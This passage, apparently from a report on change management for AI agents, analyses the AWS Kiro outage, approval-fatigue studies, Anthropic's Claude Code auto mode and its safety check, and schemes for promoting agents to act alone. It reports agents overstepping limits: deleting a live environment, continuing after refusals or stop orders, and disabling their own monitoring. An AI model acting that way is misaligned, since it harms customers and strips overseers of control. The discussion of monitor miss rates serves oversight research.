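| Documents to update | The agent's specification, the list of credentials and the night-shift instructions |
| Pre-startup review | The administrator confirms that the login can change only the currency field, that the database refuses a 201st correction, that a backup restores correctly and that staff have finished training |
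| Reopens if | The model version, tools, credentials or limits change, or the employee who checks the corrections leaves |

The pre-startup review mostly tests whether the agent can be made to exceed its limits. A trial in which the agent corrected ten ordinary records would be like Nypro's leak test, which confirmed that the bypass worked under conditions close to normal. The administrator also needs to know what happens when the agent reaches the 201st record or tries to change an amount instead of a currency.

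The record has two signatures because the two people know different things. The administrator can judge whether the login is as limited as the record shows, but may not know how much a wrong refund costs. The finance director knows the cost and is accountable for it, but would probably be no better at inspecting a database login than Nypro's chemical engineers were at checking a pipe. The stand-in entry follows the court's recommendation that managers take special care over decisions that would normally fall to the holder of a vacant post.

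### Delay and paperwork

Many engineers would object that such reviews are slow and soon turn into form-filling. The Flixborough inquiry's findings give this objection some support. The works held about 434,000 gallons of flammable liquids, but the local authority had licensed 8,500. The Department of Employment's report calls such an ineffective licensing system useless, although the unlicensed storage played no part in the explosion. The missing signatures on Piper Alpha's permits are similar evidence. But neither accident involved a formal management-of-change procedure, so they cannot show how often that procedure becomes a formality.

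Reviews also take up the time of the people best able to spot a problem. Blackman was the only person at the meeting who worried about the restart, and the court attributed his mistakes to overwork. It recommended running plants so that managers face as few critical decisions as possible in any given period. A database administrator who must review every reworded instruction will have less attention for a request for write access.

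Screening answers much of this objection by keeping minor changes away from the reviewers. Suppose a team makes 50 changes to its agents in a month, and 40 match the approved specifications. At two minutes each, screening all 50 takes less than two hours, and only ten need further review. If three of those ten meet one of the eight tests, the decider sees three changes instead of 50.

Screening can still fail if the person doing it does not recognise a significant change. Everyone at the Flixborough meeting would probably have called the bypass minor. But comparing a change with a written specification takes less expertise than judging its risk. A specification that listed six reactors would have ruled out five reactors and a pipe. Anyone who wants to skip a review should therefore have to identify the part of the specification that the change satisfies.

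A team could also avoid the screening by making a large change in small steps. A $5 increase in the refund limit might count as minimal, but 20 of them would raise the limit by $100. The nuclear rule does not fully prevent this, because the operator compares each new change with a safety report that is treated as including the earlier ones. A company that uses agents could prevent it by comparing every change with the specification at the last full promotion decision.

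A demotion should not have to wait for any of this. If the currency agent starts damaging records at 2 am, the night shift should withdraw its write access immediately and fill in the record later. They still need to fill it in because taking an automatic system out of service can create another hazard, as happened when Occidental left Piper Alpha's fire pumps on manual. In the retailer's case, someone has to make sure staff correct the currencies by hand before the next morning's payments.

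## Engineers who grant the access themselves: coding agents in live systems

An engineer who uses a coding agent, a program that writes and runs software on request, can often give it write access without a change record. The agent usually works through the engineer's login, so it can change or delete whatever the engineer can, unless someone has set a narrower limit. The same person therefore proposes letting the agent act, decides whether to allow it, and saves time if it does.

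### The outage at Amazon Web Services

In mid-December 2025, customers in mainland China lost the use of AWS Cost Explorer, which shows them what they spend on Amazon's cloud. According to the technology news site GeekWire, the Financial Times reported in February 2026 that the interruption lasted 13 hours and involved one of Amazon's own AI tools. The newspaper cited four people familiar with the matter. Engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the whole set-up in which the software runs. That is a normal repair for a test copy that nobody depends on, but when the environment is live, customers have to wait until the rebuild is finished.

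Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Kiro by default asks its user before acting, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* adds that the agent had the same permissions as staff, without the approval that staff changes usually need. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent work without intervening, and called the result "small but entirely foreseeable". The published accounts don't make clear whether the engineer approved the deletion at a prompt or had switched the prompts off.

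Amazon published a rebuttal within a day. It acknowledged the outage but said that the interruption was brief, that it affected one service in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it. Amazon blamed a "misconfigured role" (a set of permissions that a person or program can take on) and argued that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It also denied that a second outage had affected AWS, and an AWS spokesperson told GeekWire that this incident took place elsewhere in Amazon. The Decoder identifies the tool in the second incident as Amazon Q Developer, another coding assistant.

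The newspaper's sources were anonymous, and Amazon sells Kiro, so neither account is disinterested. But both describe access that was too broad. Amazon is right that a badly configured role is dangerous whoever uses it. Its comparison with other tools is less convincing, because an ordinary script deletes an environment only if someone wrote that command into it. Companies can give engineers broad permissions partly because they trust them not to use most of them. An agent chooses its own steps and may use any permission it has, so a role that is reasonable for an engineer can be too broad for the engineer's agent.

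Amazon now requires peer review for access to production, the live systems that customers use. A second engineer has to approve the access, much as an issuing authority has to sign a permit to work. A reviewer on the same team may share the deadline, though, and may soon want their own request approved. The review also covers access but not each later action, so it protects customers only if the reviewer checks how much the role allows.

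### What engineers do with approval prompts

A default like Kiro's protects a live system only if the engineer reads the prompts. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked software practitioners how they handle permission prompts. They interviewed 18 people between June and August 2026 and used the interviews to build a questionnaire, which 115 others answered. Eight of the 115 had never noticed an agent asking for permission, so only the other 107 answered the questions about these prompts.

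Fewer than half of the 107 respondents said they read requests carefully. About a third skim them, and a fifth approve by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers suspect the true share is higher. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after repeatedly seeing similar requests. Another said they had three hours to deliver something, read nothing, and shipped the result because it worked.

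Engineers pay more attention when a request looks dangerous. About 77% check more closely when an agent asks to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% do so when a request is unexpected. About 62% would never give an agent sensitive data, and 56% would never give it full administrator rights. Only 23% would never allow deletion, although 69% are less willing to allow it than other actions. Most would therefore at least consider the kind of request that preceded the AWS outage.

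The percentages may not hold for engineers in general, because the respondents described their own habits and the researchers recruited them through professional contacts and social media. The study's warning about repeated approvals is easier to generalise. Someone who has clicked "allow" 200 times may have been tired or in a hurry for most of them, so a company that treated those clicks as evidence of trust could give an agent more freedom to act because its supervisor had stopped reading its requests.

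### Why approvals and interruptions both rise

Anthropic's study of Claude Code used logs rather than recollections. The agent asks for approval of each action by default, but users can switch to full automatic approval. By their 750th session, users do this about twice as often as in their first 50. Experienced users also interrupt the agent in about 9% of turns (the work it does between an instruction and its next stop), nearly twice the rate of new users.

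These trends are compatible because how often people approve or interrupt depends on how they supervise, not only on how closely they watch. An engineer who approves each step can stop a bad one by refusing it and seldom needs to interrupt. Once the prompts are off, interrupting is the only way to step in. Anthropic concludes that experienced users are still monitoring the agent but have changed how they supervise it.

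Interruptions would probably rise after this switch even if the engineer watched less closely, so the higher rate is weak evidence of vigilance. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, only 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some came because users already had all the help they needed. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they correct the agent in about 3% of turns. The published figures are also averages, so the users who approve everything may not be the ones who interrupt.

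Interrupting works only if the engineer notices in time. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and a delete command can take effect in less. Claude Code also stopped on its own to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Only 11% of its stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting.

### Rules written in advance

Engineers could avoid repeated permission prompts by writing rules beforehand, such as letting the agent read any file but never delete one. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested such rules with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised the same simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions involving email, a calendar and a trip to the airport. The day's tasks required 11 of these actions, while the other seven, such as buying a $25 lounge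 pass or reading private messages, went beyond them.

One group approved or refused each action. For another, an AI model allowed eight actions and referred ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. Before the day began, the remaining participants set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information.

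| | Person approves every action | AI model screens, person decides the rest | Person writes rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Share of overreaching actions that went ahead | 40% | 46% | 60% |

The participants who wrote their own rules let the most overreach through. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions, and then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. "Never" rules stopped every overreaching action they covered, but participants wrote only 16. Perhaps setting some rules made people feel they had already dealt with the dangerous cases, though the experiment did not test this.

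This result calls for caution because participants could not lose any real money or data, and Yan recruited some of the rule-writing group later, without random assignment. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference from the group that approved every action remained statistically reliable. Some of the overreach was also harmless, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% of that group allowed. Excluding that call, the share of overreach the group allowed falls from 40% to 32%. Its members still allowed about one unrequested action in three, even though they saw a plain description of each one and had only 18 to consider.

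### An instruction is not a grant of authority

Some of the engineers Salerno and colleagues interviewed had trouble with agent actions that their permissions allowed. One gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change a single project, but it changed other projects as well. Another refused several of an agent's requests, and the agent then stopped asking and continued with a different approach. The engineer could not tell whether that approach complied with the refusals.

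AI companies have had similar problems with their own agents. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its agents treated routine coding instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

Asking an agent for a result does not give it permission to use every means its login allows. The person asking may not have the authority to permit some of them. An engineer can ask an agent to repair a program, but if the security team owns the alarms on that program, the engineer cannot authorise anyone to turn them off.

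The division of work between people and agents makes this gap easy to overlook. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do), while Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions (how to do it). Deleting an environment to repair it is an execution decision, so an engineer can choose sensibly what to fix and never consider that the agent might fix it that way.

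An instruction is not a dependable limit either, so the limit has to be built into the login, as with a permit. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it started deleting messages from her real inbox and continued after she told it to stop.

### How many companies let agents act

Surveys suggest that companies are granting these permissions quickly. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) describes a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. About 70% said they now let AI take decisions and actions that would have required human approval a year earlier. *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (Salivio, 2026) reports on a Stack Overflow survey of 1,100 developers and other technology professionals, which found that most organisations still limit their agents' autonomy. The two findings do not contradict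 each other, because a company that lets an agent act without approval on one trivial task would count towards the 70% as much as a company that lets agents do so everywhere.

Fewer companies, about three in ten in the survey Zorz describes, would let an agent change a production environment with nobody checking its work. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, gives a higher figure from a survey of organisations that already use autonomous agents. In August 2026, 56% of them allowed some production changes after automated tests alone, or planned to within a year, down from 75% in July. A drop of 19 points in a month may reflect a shift in opinion after bad news, but it may also mean that different people answered.

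Controls have not kept up. In a survey of 1,754 business and government leaders for the consultancy EY, 41% said agents could make or approve material business decisions, while 6% could monitor most or all of their agents, detect problems and recover from them (EconoTimes, *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings*, 2026). Mascellino (2026) reports that 65% of enterprises have seen AI agents act out of scope, though "out of scope" could cover anything from an extra file to a deleted database.

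A quarter of the respondents in Zorz's article named an explicit definition of what an agent may do as one of their two main controls, making it the least chosen option. Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio says in the article that companies plan to tighten an agent's permissions once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes." Illumio has a commercial interest in tighter permissions, but something similar happened on Piper Alpha, where staff left the fire pumps on manual.

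### The engineer as decider

Engineers have a good claim to decide because they understand the task. For an Anthropic analysis of coding sessions, Claude read the transcripts and rated each person's expertise at the task. People rated as novices reached a verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28 to 33% for people rated intermediate or better. When a session ran into trouble, experts rescued it in 15% of cases and novices in 4%. Success meant finishing the job, so the figures don't measure whether experts are better at avoiding damage to other systems. But they suggest that a manager who doesn't know the task would supervise the agent less well.

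An engineer who is already watching can also stop the agent within seconds. Requiring outside approval for every action would waste a lot of reviewers' time on actions that could be undone. In Anthropic's sample of about a million actions by customers' agents, only 0.8% appeared irreversible.

The main argument against letting the engineer decide is that the engineer saves time while customers may lose the service. The loss can be much larger than it was with Cost Explorer. In March 2026 Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in a week, and in one of them customers could not check out for six hours, according to Fortune (2026). A later Fortune article describes an internal document that listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents until someone removed the reference. Amazon replied that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and that AI did not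 cause it. It accepted that its systems had let one team's mistake spread further than it should have, and an agent working through an engineer's login could spread a mistake in the same way.

Engineers do face some of the consequences, since they may have to repair the damage at night and explain it the next day. They are also under pressure to use the tools. TechRadar reports that Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding every week. A careful engineer may hesitate to work more slowly than others, particularly if colleagues have already switched off their approval prompts.

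These arguments apply to different actions. If the agent works on a test copy or the engineer's own unfinished code, any damage affects only the engineer and is easy to undo, so there is little reason to involve anyone else. If it works on a live system, the person responsible for that system should decide what the agent may do there. The engineer can propose the access, supply the evidence for it and keep the power to withdraw the access at once. Nandakumara divides responsibility within the company in a similar way, with the business leader who approved the use answering for the outcome and the head of security answering for the limits on access and how quickly someone can stop the agent.

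A company with three engineers may have nobody independent to ask, and at a larger one the reviewer may be asleep when a service fails at 3 am. For such cases, the company could prepare an emergency login that the engineer on duty could give to an agent without asking. The login would expire after an hour and would let the agent restart services and restore earlier versions, but not delete an environment. Someone else would review its use the next morning. An engineer who thought the only remedy was to delete and rebuild the environment would have to do it by hand or wake a colleague.

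## A vendor that changes the default: automatic approvals in Claude Code

An engineer who switches off approval prompts moves one agent on one computer from advising to acting. The vendor can do the same for most of its customers at once by changing its software's default mode. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default mode in Claude Code on several of its plans.

In auto mode, Claude acts without asking the engineer to approve each action. It can freely read files and edit those in the project folder. A second AI model checks most other actions before they run and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the customer's own systems. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the engineer for approval.

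### From an option to the starting mode

Claude Code originally asked for approval before every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction that can run programs or delete files). On 24 March, Anthropic introduced automatic approvals as a preview that engineers on the Team plan could switch on (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). It extended the option to the Pro plan in May (*Week 21 · May 18–22, 2026*, 2026) and in June to customers who use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud (Anthropic, 2026). The table shows the main steps.

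| Date in 2026 | Change | Who could refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 24 March | Auto mode becomes an option on the Team plan | Users, by leaving it off; administrators, by disabling it |
| 10 July | It becomes an option for all Claude Code users | The same people, in the same ways |
| 14 August | New Claude Code sessions start in auto mode on the Pro, Max and Team plans | Users, by switching back; Team administrators, by setting another starting mode or disabling auto mode |
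| 28 September | New Claude Code sessions start in auto mode on every plan, including Enterprise | Users, by switching back; Team and Enterprise administrators, through the same two settings |
| Late October | Auto mode begins to become the default in most other Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans | Users, by choosing another mode; Team owners, through their organisation's settings |

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that if an administrator sets only the starting mode, engineers can still switch to auto mode during a session. Disabling auto mode removes it from the menu, and Anthropic says users cannot override this when the administrator sets it centrally. An administrator who wants to keep the prompts therefore has to disable auto mode.

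Enterprise customers got the new default later. In August, Anthropic left them in manual mode so that administrators could review the change, and promised to notify them before their default changed (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). On 28 September, Anthropic's changelog (2026) listed auto mode as the starting mode on every plan for Claude Code sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor, unless someone had chosen another mode.

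In an update of 22 October, Anthropic promised to email Enterprise administrators before auto mode became the default for their organisations. The update mainly concerned apps other than Claude Code, where auto mode was already the default. In Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, new tasks on Enterprise plans still start with manual approval, except in a side panel for the Chrome browser, according to Anthropic's support pages. Claude Code also still starts with manual approval for organisations that have applied Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law.

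Users and administrators could refuse at every step, but the result of doing nothing changed. In March, an engineer who ignored the announcement kept the approval prompts, but by October, ignoring it meant having an agent that acted without them. Anthropic asked people who had chosen a different starting mode whether they wanted to switch, and showed a notice at the start of a session to those who had never chosen one. An Enterprise administrator on holiday in late September could have returned to find agents acting without approval, although nobody at their company had decided that they should.

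### Prompts that people stop reading

Anthropic's main reason for the change was approval fatigue, the loss of attention when people have to approve one request after another. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the company put the figure at 97%.

A high approval rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, an engineer who reads all of them carefully will approve at least 97. Comparing this rate with how often users approve plans is more informative. Claude can present a plan for a whole task before starting, and users reject 39% of these plans. Some of those rejections must come from design preferences rather than concerns about danger. But they show that people object when they see one proposal in plain language instead of dozens of separate commands.

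Many users were already avoiding the permission prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point either skipped all permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. This fits the earlier finding that engineers loosen permissions as they gain experience. Other users had written rules so broad that Claude could run almost any program without asking.

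Auto mode suspends those broad rules while it is on. The new default therefore gives an agent more freedom to act if its engineer read the prompts, but if anything, less if its engineer had stopped seeing them. It does less about the riskiest habit, which is starting Claude Code with no checks at all, because people who have set it up that way can decline the offer to switch.

### One dangerous command among the routine ones

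To compare people with the automated check, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The research company recorded whether the tester approved it, and nothing dangerous ran even if they did. Anthropic gave the same commands to the automated check.

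The testers blocked 143 commands (13.6%), and the check blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reported that the check blocked 800 commands that the testers allowed, and that the testers blocked six that the check allowed. The other figures in this table follow by subtraction.

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person allowed | 800 | 110 | 910 |
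| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring both the person and the check to approve every command would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. That is 800 more than the person alone and six more than the check alone. Stopping those six, about half a percentage point, would have required somebody to read every prompt.

A second reviewer helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. These testers caught about 15% of the commands that the check blocked, but only 5% of those it missed. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, they would have caught about 16 of its 116 misses instead of six. The commands that the check missed were apparently hard for people to catch too.

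The testers also got worse with repetition. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed the same. Fatigue explains only part of their poor result, since they let most dangerous commands through even when they were fresh. Some may not have recognised the danger, or may have assumed that commands in a test environment were harmless.

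That last possibility limits how far the result applies to an engineer at work. The testers had no data of their own to lose, and someone about to delete their employer's database would have more reason to read the prompt. But people often take more care when they know they are being evaluated, so the testers could have been either more or less careful than engineers at work.

The experiment also measured only dangerous commands, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. In Anthropic's March results, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from the company's own employees' sessions, so it did not get its high score by blocking everything. An engineer would seldom notice wrongful blocks at that rate.

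After a block, users can still look at the action and allow it. If they gave these decisions no more thought than the testers gave an ordinary prompt, they would undo much of the benefit. They would probably be more careful, since blocks are rare and the software has marked the action as risky. But a warning may not be enough, since Yan's participants allowed nearly half of the overreaching actions that a model had referred to them.

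### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session on how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 out of 10 meant damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from a production database.

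Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm of at least that severity that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode. The rate was higher in manual sessions at every level of severity Anthropic tested.

These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so the comparison could reverse if the safety systems flagged the two modes at different rates. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and the systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto-mode sessions. The flagged sessions would then include 63 manual sessions with serious harm (6.3% of 1,000) and 72 auto-mode sessions with serious harm (2.4% of 3,000). Nothing suggests that the rates differed in this way, but Anthropic published neither the rates nor the number of sessions.

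Auto mode was still optional, so users also picked their own mode. Anthropic was advising people to review high-stakes work by hand, and those who did would have put their riskiest tasks into the manual group. Some manual users may also have had broad rules that let commands run without a prompt, so nobody reviewed them. Auto mode's longer sessions, however, give the agent more time to do damage, which would make auto mode's lower figure more impressive.

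The grading is also uncertain because a model did it and could have misjudged what the user wanted. If that model tended to miss the same things as the check, it would overlook harm that the check let through. The result is useful evidence that auto mode did not cause a wave of serious damage, but much weaker evidence that switching a particular team to auto mode would cut its serious incidents by more than half.

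### What the person knows and the check does not

The check looks worse in the March results, where it missed 17% (about nine) of 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped what its user wanted. Anthropic collected these from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic has changed the check since then, so the current rate may be lower.

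In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, if a user asked Claude to clean up a proposed code change and Claude tried to overwrite the project's shared history, the check had to determine whether the request covered that.

Knowing their own intentions helps users here, though it did not help the 1,053 testers. The testers' commands were dangerous whatever the user had meant, whereas in the 52 real cases, whether an action was acceptable depended entirely on what the user intended. Employees refused some of these actions themselves, so some engineers were reading their prompts. The cases do not show how often people catch such mistakes, because Anthropic chose them partly from the ones employees caught.

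Anthropic acknowledged in March that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. In August the company still recommended that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live infrastructure. This advice makes sense if the reviewer knows the system and sees few prompts, even though people in one study missed 86% of dangerous commands. An engineer who gets three requests a week about the live database will probably check each one more carefully than a tester on the fifty-first prompt of the day.

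A customer can arrange this without giving up auto mode. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* describes rules that require a prompt before particular commands, so that the check cannot approve those commands on the user's behalf. Other rules forbid a command. The retailer with the refund agent could forbid its coding agents from deleting the live refund database, require a prompt before any change to the database's structure, and leave the rest to the check.

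### Anthropic as the decider

Anthropic sees far more sessions than any customer does. A retailer might suspect that its ten engineers approve prompts without reading them, but it could not easily run an experiment with 1,053 people to find out. When Anthropic improves its check, every customer gets the improvement, including those who have not yet been attacked. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, gave Anthropic examples of attacks that had got past the check, and Anthropic used them to strengthen it. Apollo then tested the improved check on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of those the old check had missed, though it also missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

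The vendor can also demote the agent quickly. Anthropic can turn auto mode off from its own servers, and new sessions then start in manual mode. A customer's safety committee could act only for that customer, and most customers would take longer to learn that something was wrong.

The same control can unsettle customers. On 29 September Anthropic made auto mode the default for some scripts that run Claude Code with nobody watching, mainly at customers who use another company's cloud or have turned off usage reporting. On 16 October it reversed the change. If a company had set no mode for these scripts, their authority to act changed twice in 17 days without the company deciding anything. After the reversal, actions that needed approval failed unless the company had approved them in advance.

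Anthropic has a commercial interest in auto mode. Agents that can work through the night are more useful and easier to sell, and customers who pay by usage spend more when an agent works longer. Anthropic reports that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code). These users chose the mode, so they may already have been more productive. Anthropic has also stopped charging for the check on several plans, which removes one reason to avoid it.

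Anthropic's conduct is partly reassuring. It uses auto mode by default for its own work with Claude Code, so it is exposed to some of the check's mistakes. In one long session, the check stopped Claude from shutting down training jobs on hundreds of processors. Anthropic also published the 17% miss rate and called it "the honest number". But it published the figure while auto mode was optional, and left it out of the August announcement that changed the default. A customer who read only that announcement would have learned that the check missed 11% of clearly dangerous commands, but nothing about the harder cases.

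Anthropic published unfavourable results, but it still has a conflict of interest because it also chose what to compare. It asked whether auto mode was at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts. Anthropic designed those prompts and decided how often they appeared, so manual approval performed poorly partly because of Anthropic's own design. A third option would be to ask only about actions that are hard to undo, and to describe each one as clearly as a plan. The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that this might work, but the published comparison doesn't include this option. Outside companies helped test the check against attacks and run the experiment with the testers, but Anthropic decided how the results should affect the default.

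An average is also a poor guide to any one customer. If most teams approve everything unread and a few review carefully, a single default can make the average team safer but the careful teams less safe. Some of those careful teams are likely to be at the companies with the most to lose from a mistake.

Anthropic also does not know how each customer's systems fit together. Unless a customer supplies more detail, the check trusts only the project folder and the places where the project already stores its code. It treats a server as sensitive if the name contains a word like "production", so if a retailer keeps its live refund records on a server called "atlas", the check could treat it as a test machine. The customer can correct this by describing its systems in the settings, but someone has to know that the description is missing. Individual engineers can also add exceptions that override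 some of the company's rules, so a company has to ban outright anything it never wants an agent to do.

An update can also change what the check allows. Before version 2.1.211 of Claude Code, it let Claude upload code only to certain branches, the parallel copies in which teams keep work in progress. Since then, it has by default allowed uploads to almost any branch, except those whose names mark them as going live. In many companies, an upload to the main branch starts an automatic release to customers. A decider who approved auto mode under the old rule approved narrower permissions than the engineers now have. Under the management-of-change procedure described earlier, before installing the new version, the company would have to compare it with the approved specification.

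A retailer should therefore treat the vendor's default as a proposal backed by evidence rather than a decision about its live database. The person responsible for that database can set the starting mode, list the forbidden commands and keep the right to disable auto mode. Anthropic could make this easier by leaving each organisation in manual mode until an administrator accepts the change.

The drawback of that arrangement is that many administrators would never answer. Their engineers would go on approving prompts they had stopped reading, which, based on Anthropic's evidence, is probably worse than letting the check decide. The vendor's default may well be safer for a company where nobody will make the decision. The case for waiting is strongest at companies where someone is responsible for the live systems and would use the time to write the rules.

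## Promotion by track record: how many clean runs are enough

Whoever is responsible for a live system can review an agent's track record before letting it act. A company could also make a rule that an agent gains permission to act after a set number of successes. Published designs for such rules differ in how much a person still decides, but in all of them somebody has to choose the number.

### A separate promotion for each skill

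In June 2026, Travis Weber and Rohit Taneja of the company Pheo proposed in *The Digital Apprentice* that an agent earn permission for one skill at a time. The retailer's agent might correct currencies on its own while a person still checks its replies to customers.

Each skill begins with an observation period, in which the agent studies how people do the work and produces nothing. After a set number of sessions, a person can authorise it to write drafts, and a supervisor reviews every one. On the next tier, the agent prepares outputs for real use, but a person approves each before it takes effect. The agent moves from advising to acting when it reaches the top tier, where it acts alone and people step in only for exceptions.

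After the observation period, every move up has to satisfy this formula:

Graduate(Lᵢ → Lᵢ₊₁) ⇔ (C1 ∧ C2) ∧ (¬SCORER ∨ Q1) ∧ (H_auth = 1)

The sign ⇔ means "exactly when", ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", and ¬ means "not".

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Lᵢ → Lᵢ₊₁ | The skill moves from its current tier to the next |
| Wₜ | The latest window: a fixed number of consecutive outputs for this skill, with no overlap between windows |
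| c(x) | 1 if a person had to correct output x, otherwise 0 |
| ρ(W) | The correction rate: the sum of c(x) over a window, divided by the number of outputs in it |
| C1 | The correction rate has fallen: ρ(Wₜ) < ρ(Wₜ₋ₖ), where k is 3, so the comparison is with three windows earlier |
| C2 | The correction rate is low enough: ρ(Wₜ) ≤ τ_corr, a limit that somebody has to choose |
| SCORER | Whether the company has a validated program that grades outputs; without one, Q1 does not apply |
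| Q1 | At least a share p of the outputs in the window have a grade Q(x) of τ or higher |
| H_auth | 1 if a person has recorded an authorisation, otherwise 0 |

Suppose the retailer uses windows of 100 corrections, and staff have to fix 6, 4, 3 and 2 of the agent's entries in four successive windows. The latest rate of 2% is lower than the 6% three windows earlier, which satisfies C1. It also satisfies C2 if the company accepts 2%. The agent still cannot promote itself, so it keeps its current role until a person records an authorisation.

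Because C1 requires the correction rate to fall, an agent that needed no corrections in any window could never move up, while one that improved from 30% to 2% could. A falling rate is evidence that the agent is learning, but it doesn't help a customer who gets a wrong refund. A company could reasonably drop C1 for agents already well below the limit.

The system demotes a skill without waiting for a person to approve it when the correction rate exceeds a separate limit, or when incoming work looks too different from what the agent has handled before. To regain the permission, the agent has to satisfy the whole formula again and receive a new authorisation.

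Weber and Taneja tested part of the system on material that documents how a professional works. One AI model answered 40 to 60 prompts in each arm of the trial, and another graded the answers from 0 to 1 on six qualities. The average was 0.717 when the model only looked up passages, and 0.957 when it had a structured account of the professional's methods. When the prompts moved to a new topic, the average fell only to 0.930, but the grade for giving a clear next step fell to 0.770. Changing how the system composed its answers brought the average back to 0.957.

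The trial suggests that the system can detect and repair a drop in quality, although the paper gives no confidence intervals. The trial did not test the promotion formula, so it provides no evidence that agents that satisfy the formula later make fewer mistakes than agents that don't.

### Permissions that follow a score

AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* describes a more automatic design. Every agent starts on tier T1, where it can only read and list information. On T2 it can also write, but a person approves high-risk actions. On T3 it can execute and modify, with a review of anomalies, and on T4 it has full access, with checks only afterwards.

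A gateway between the agent and its tools enforces these tiers by checking every request against access rules. On T1, one rule forbids writing, running and deleting. Promotion removes this rule, and demotion restores it. The gateway also hides tools that the tier forbids. Because the gateway runs outside the agent's own program, the limits hold whatever the agent tries to do.

The tier depends on a score from 0 to 100, calculated over a window of the last 50 actions. Accuracy makes up 25% of the score, safety, consistency and compliance 20% each, and efficiency 15%. To enter a tier, the agent's score has to stay five points above the bottom of the tier's range for the whole window. The agent drops back only when its score reaches the bottom of the range, so small fluctuations do not keep moving it up and down. AWS does not describe any human sign-off for a promotion.

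T4 begins at 91, so an agent needs 96 to reach it. Accuracy counts for a quarter of the score, so an agent with full marks for everything else needs only 84 for accuracy (21 + 75 = 96). If the accuracy mark is the percentage of tasks done correctly, an agent that gets eight tasks in 50 wrong could gain full access. Safety has its own minimum, so a high speed mark cannot make up for a low safety mark, but accuracy has no minimum. The agent also has a single overall score. An agent on T1 can only read, so it would earn permission to write without any record of writing.

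*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, a November 2026 proposal by Mehdi Shajari, would have software continually recalculate what an agent is permitted to do. The person or organisation the agent works for sets a limit on its authority, and within that limit the agent has as much authority as current evidence justifies. For example, a trading agent might have been tested only in calm markets. When prices swing violently, that evidence no longer applies, and the agent may have to go back to recommending trades even though the agent itself hasn't changed.

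The design also rejects stale approvals. Each change of authority gets a new version number. If an order the system approved under version 41 is still in the queue when version 42 lowers the trading limit, the gateway rejects it. The order then needs a fresh authorisation under the new limit. Shajari tested the mechanism only in simulated trading.

| | *The Digital Apprentice* | AWS | *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization* |
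|---|---|---|---|
| What gains permission | One skill | The whole agent | The agent, under current conditions |
| Who or what promotes | A person, once the formula holds | A sustained score | Software, up to a ceiling that people set |
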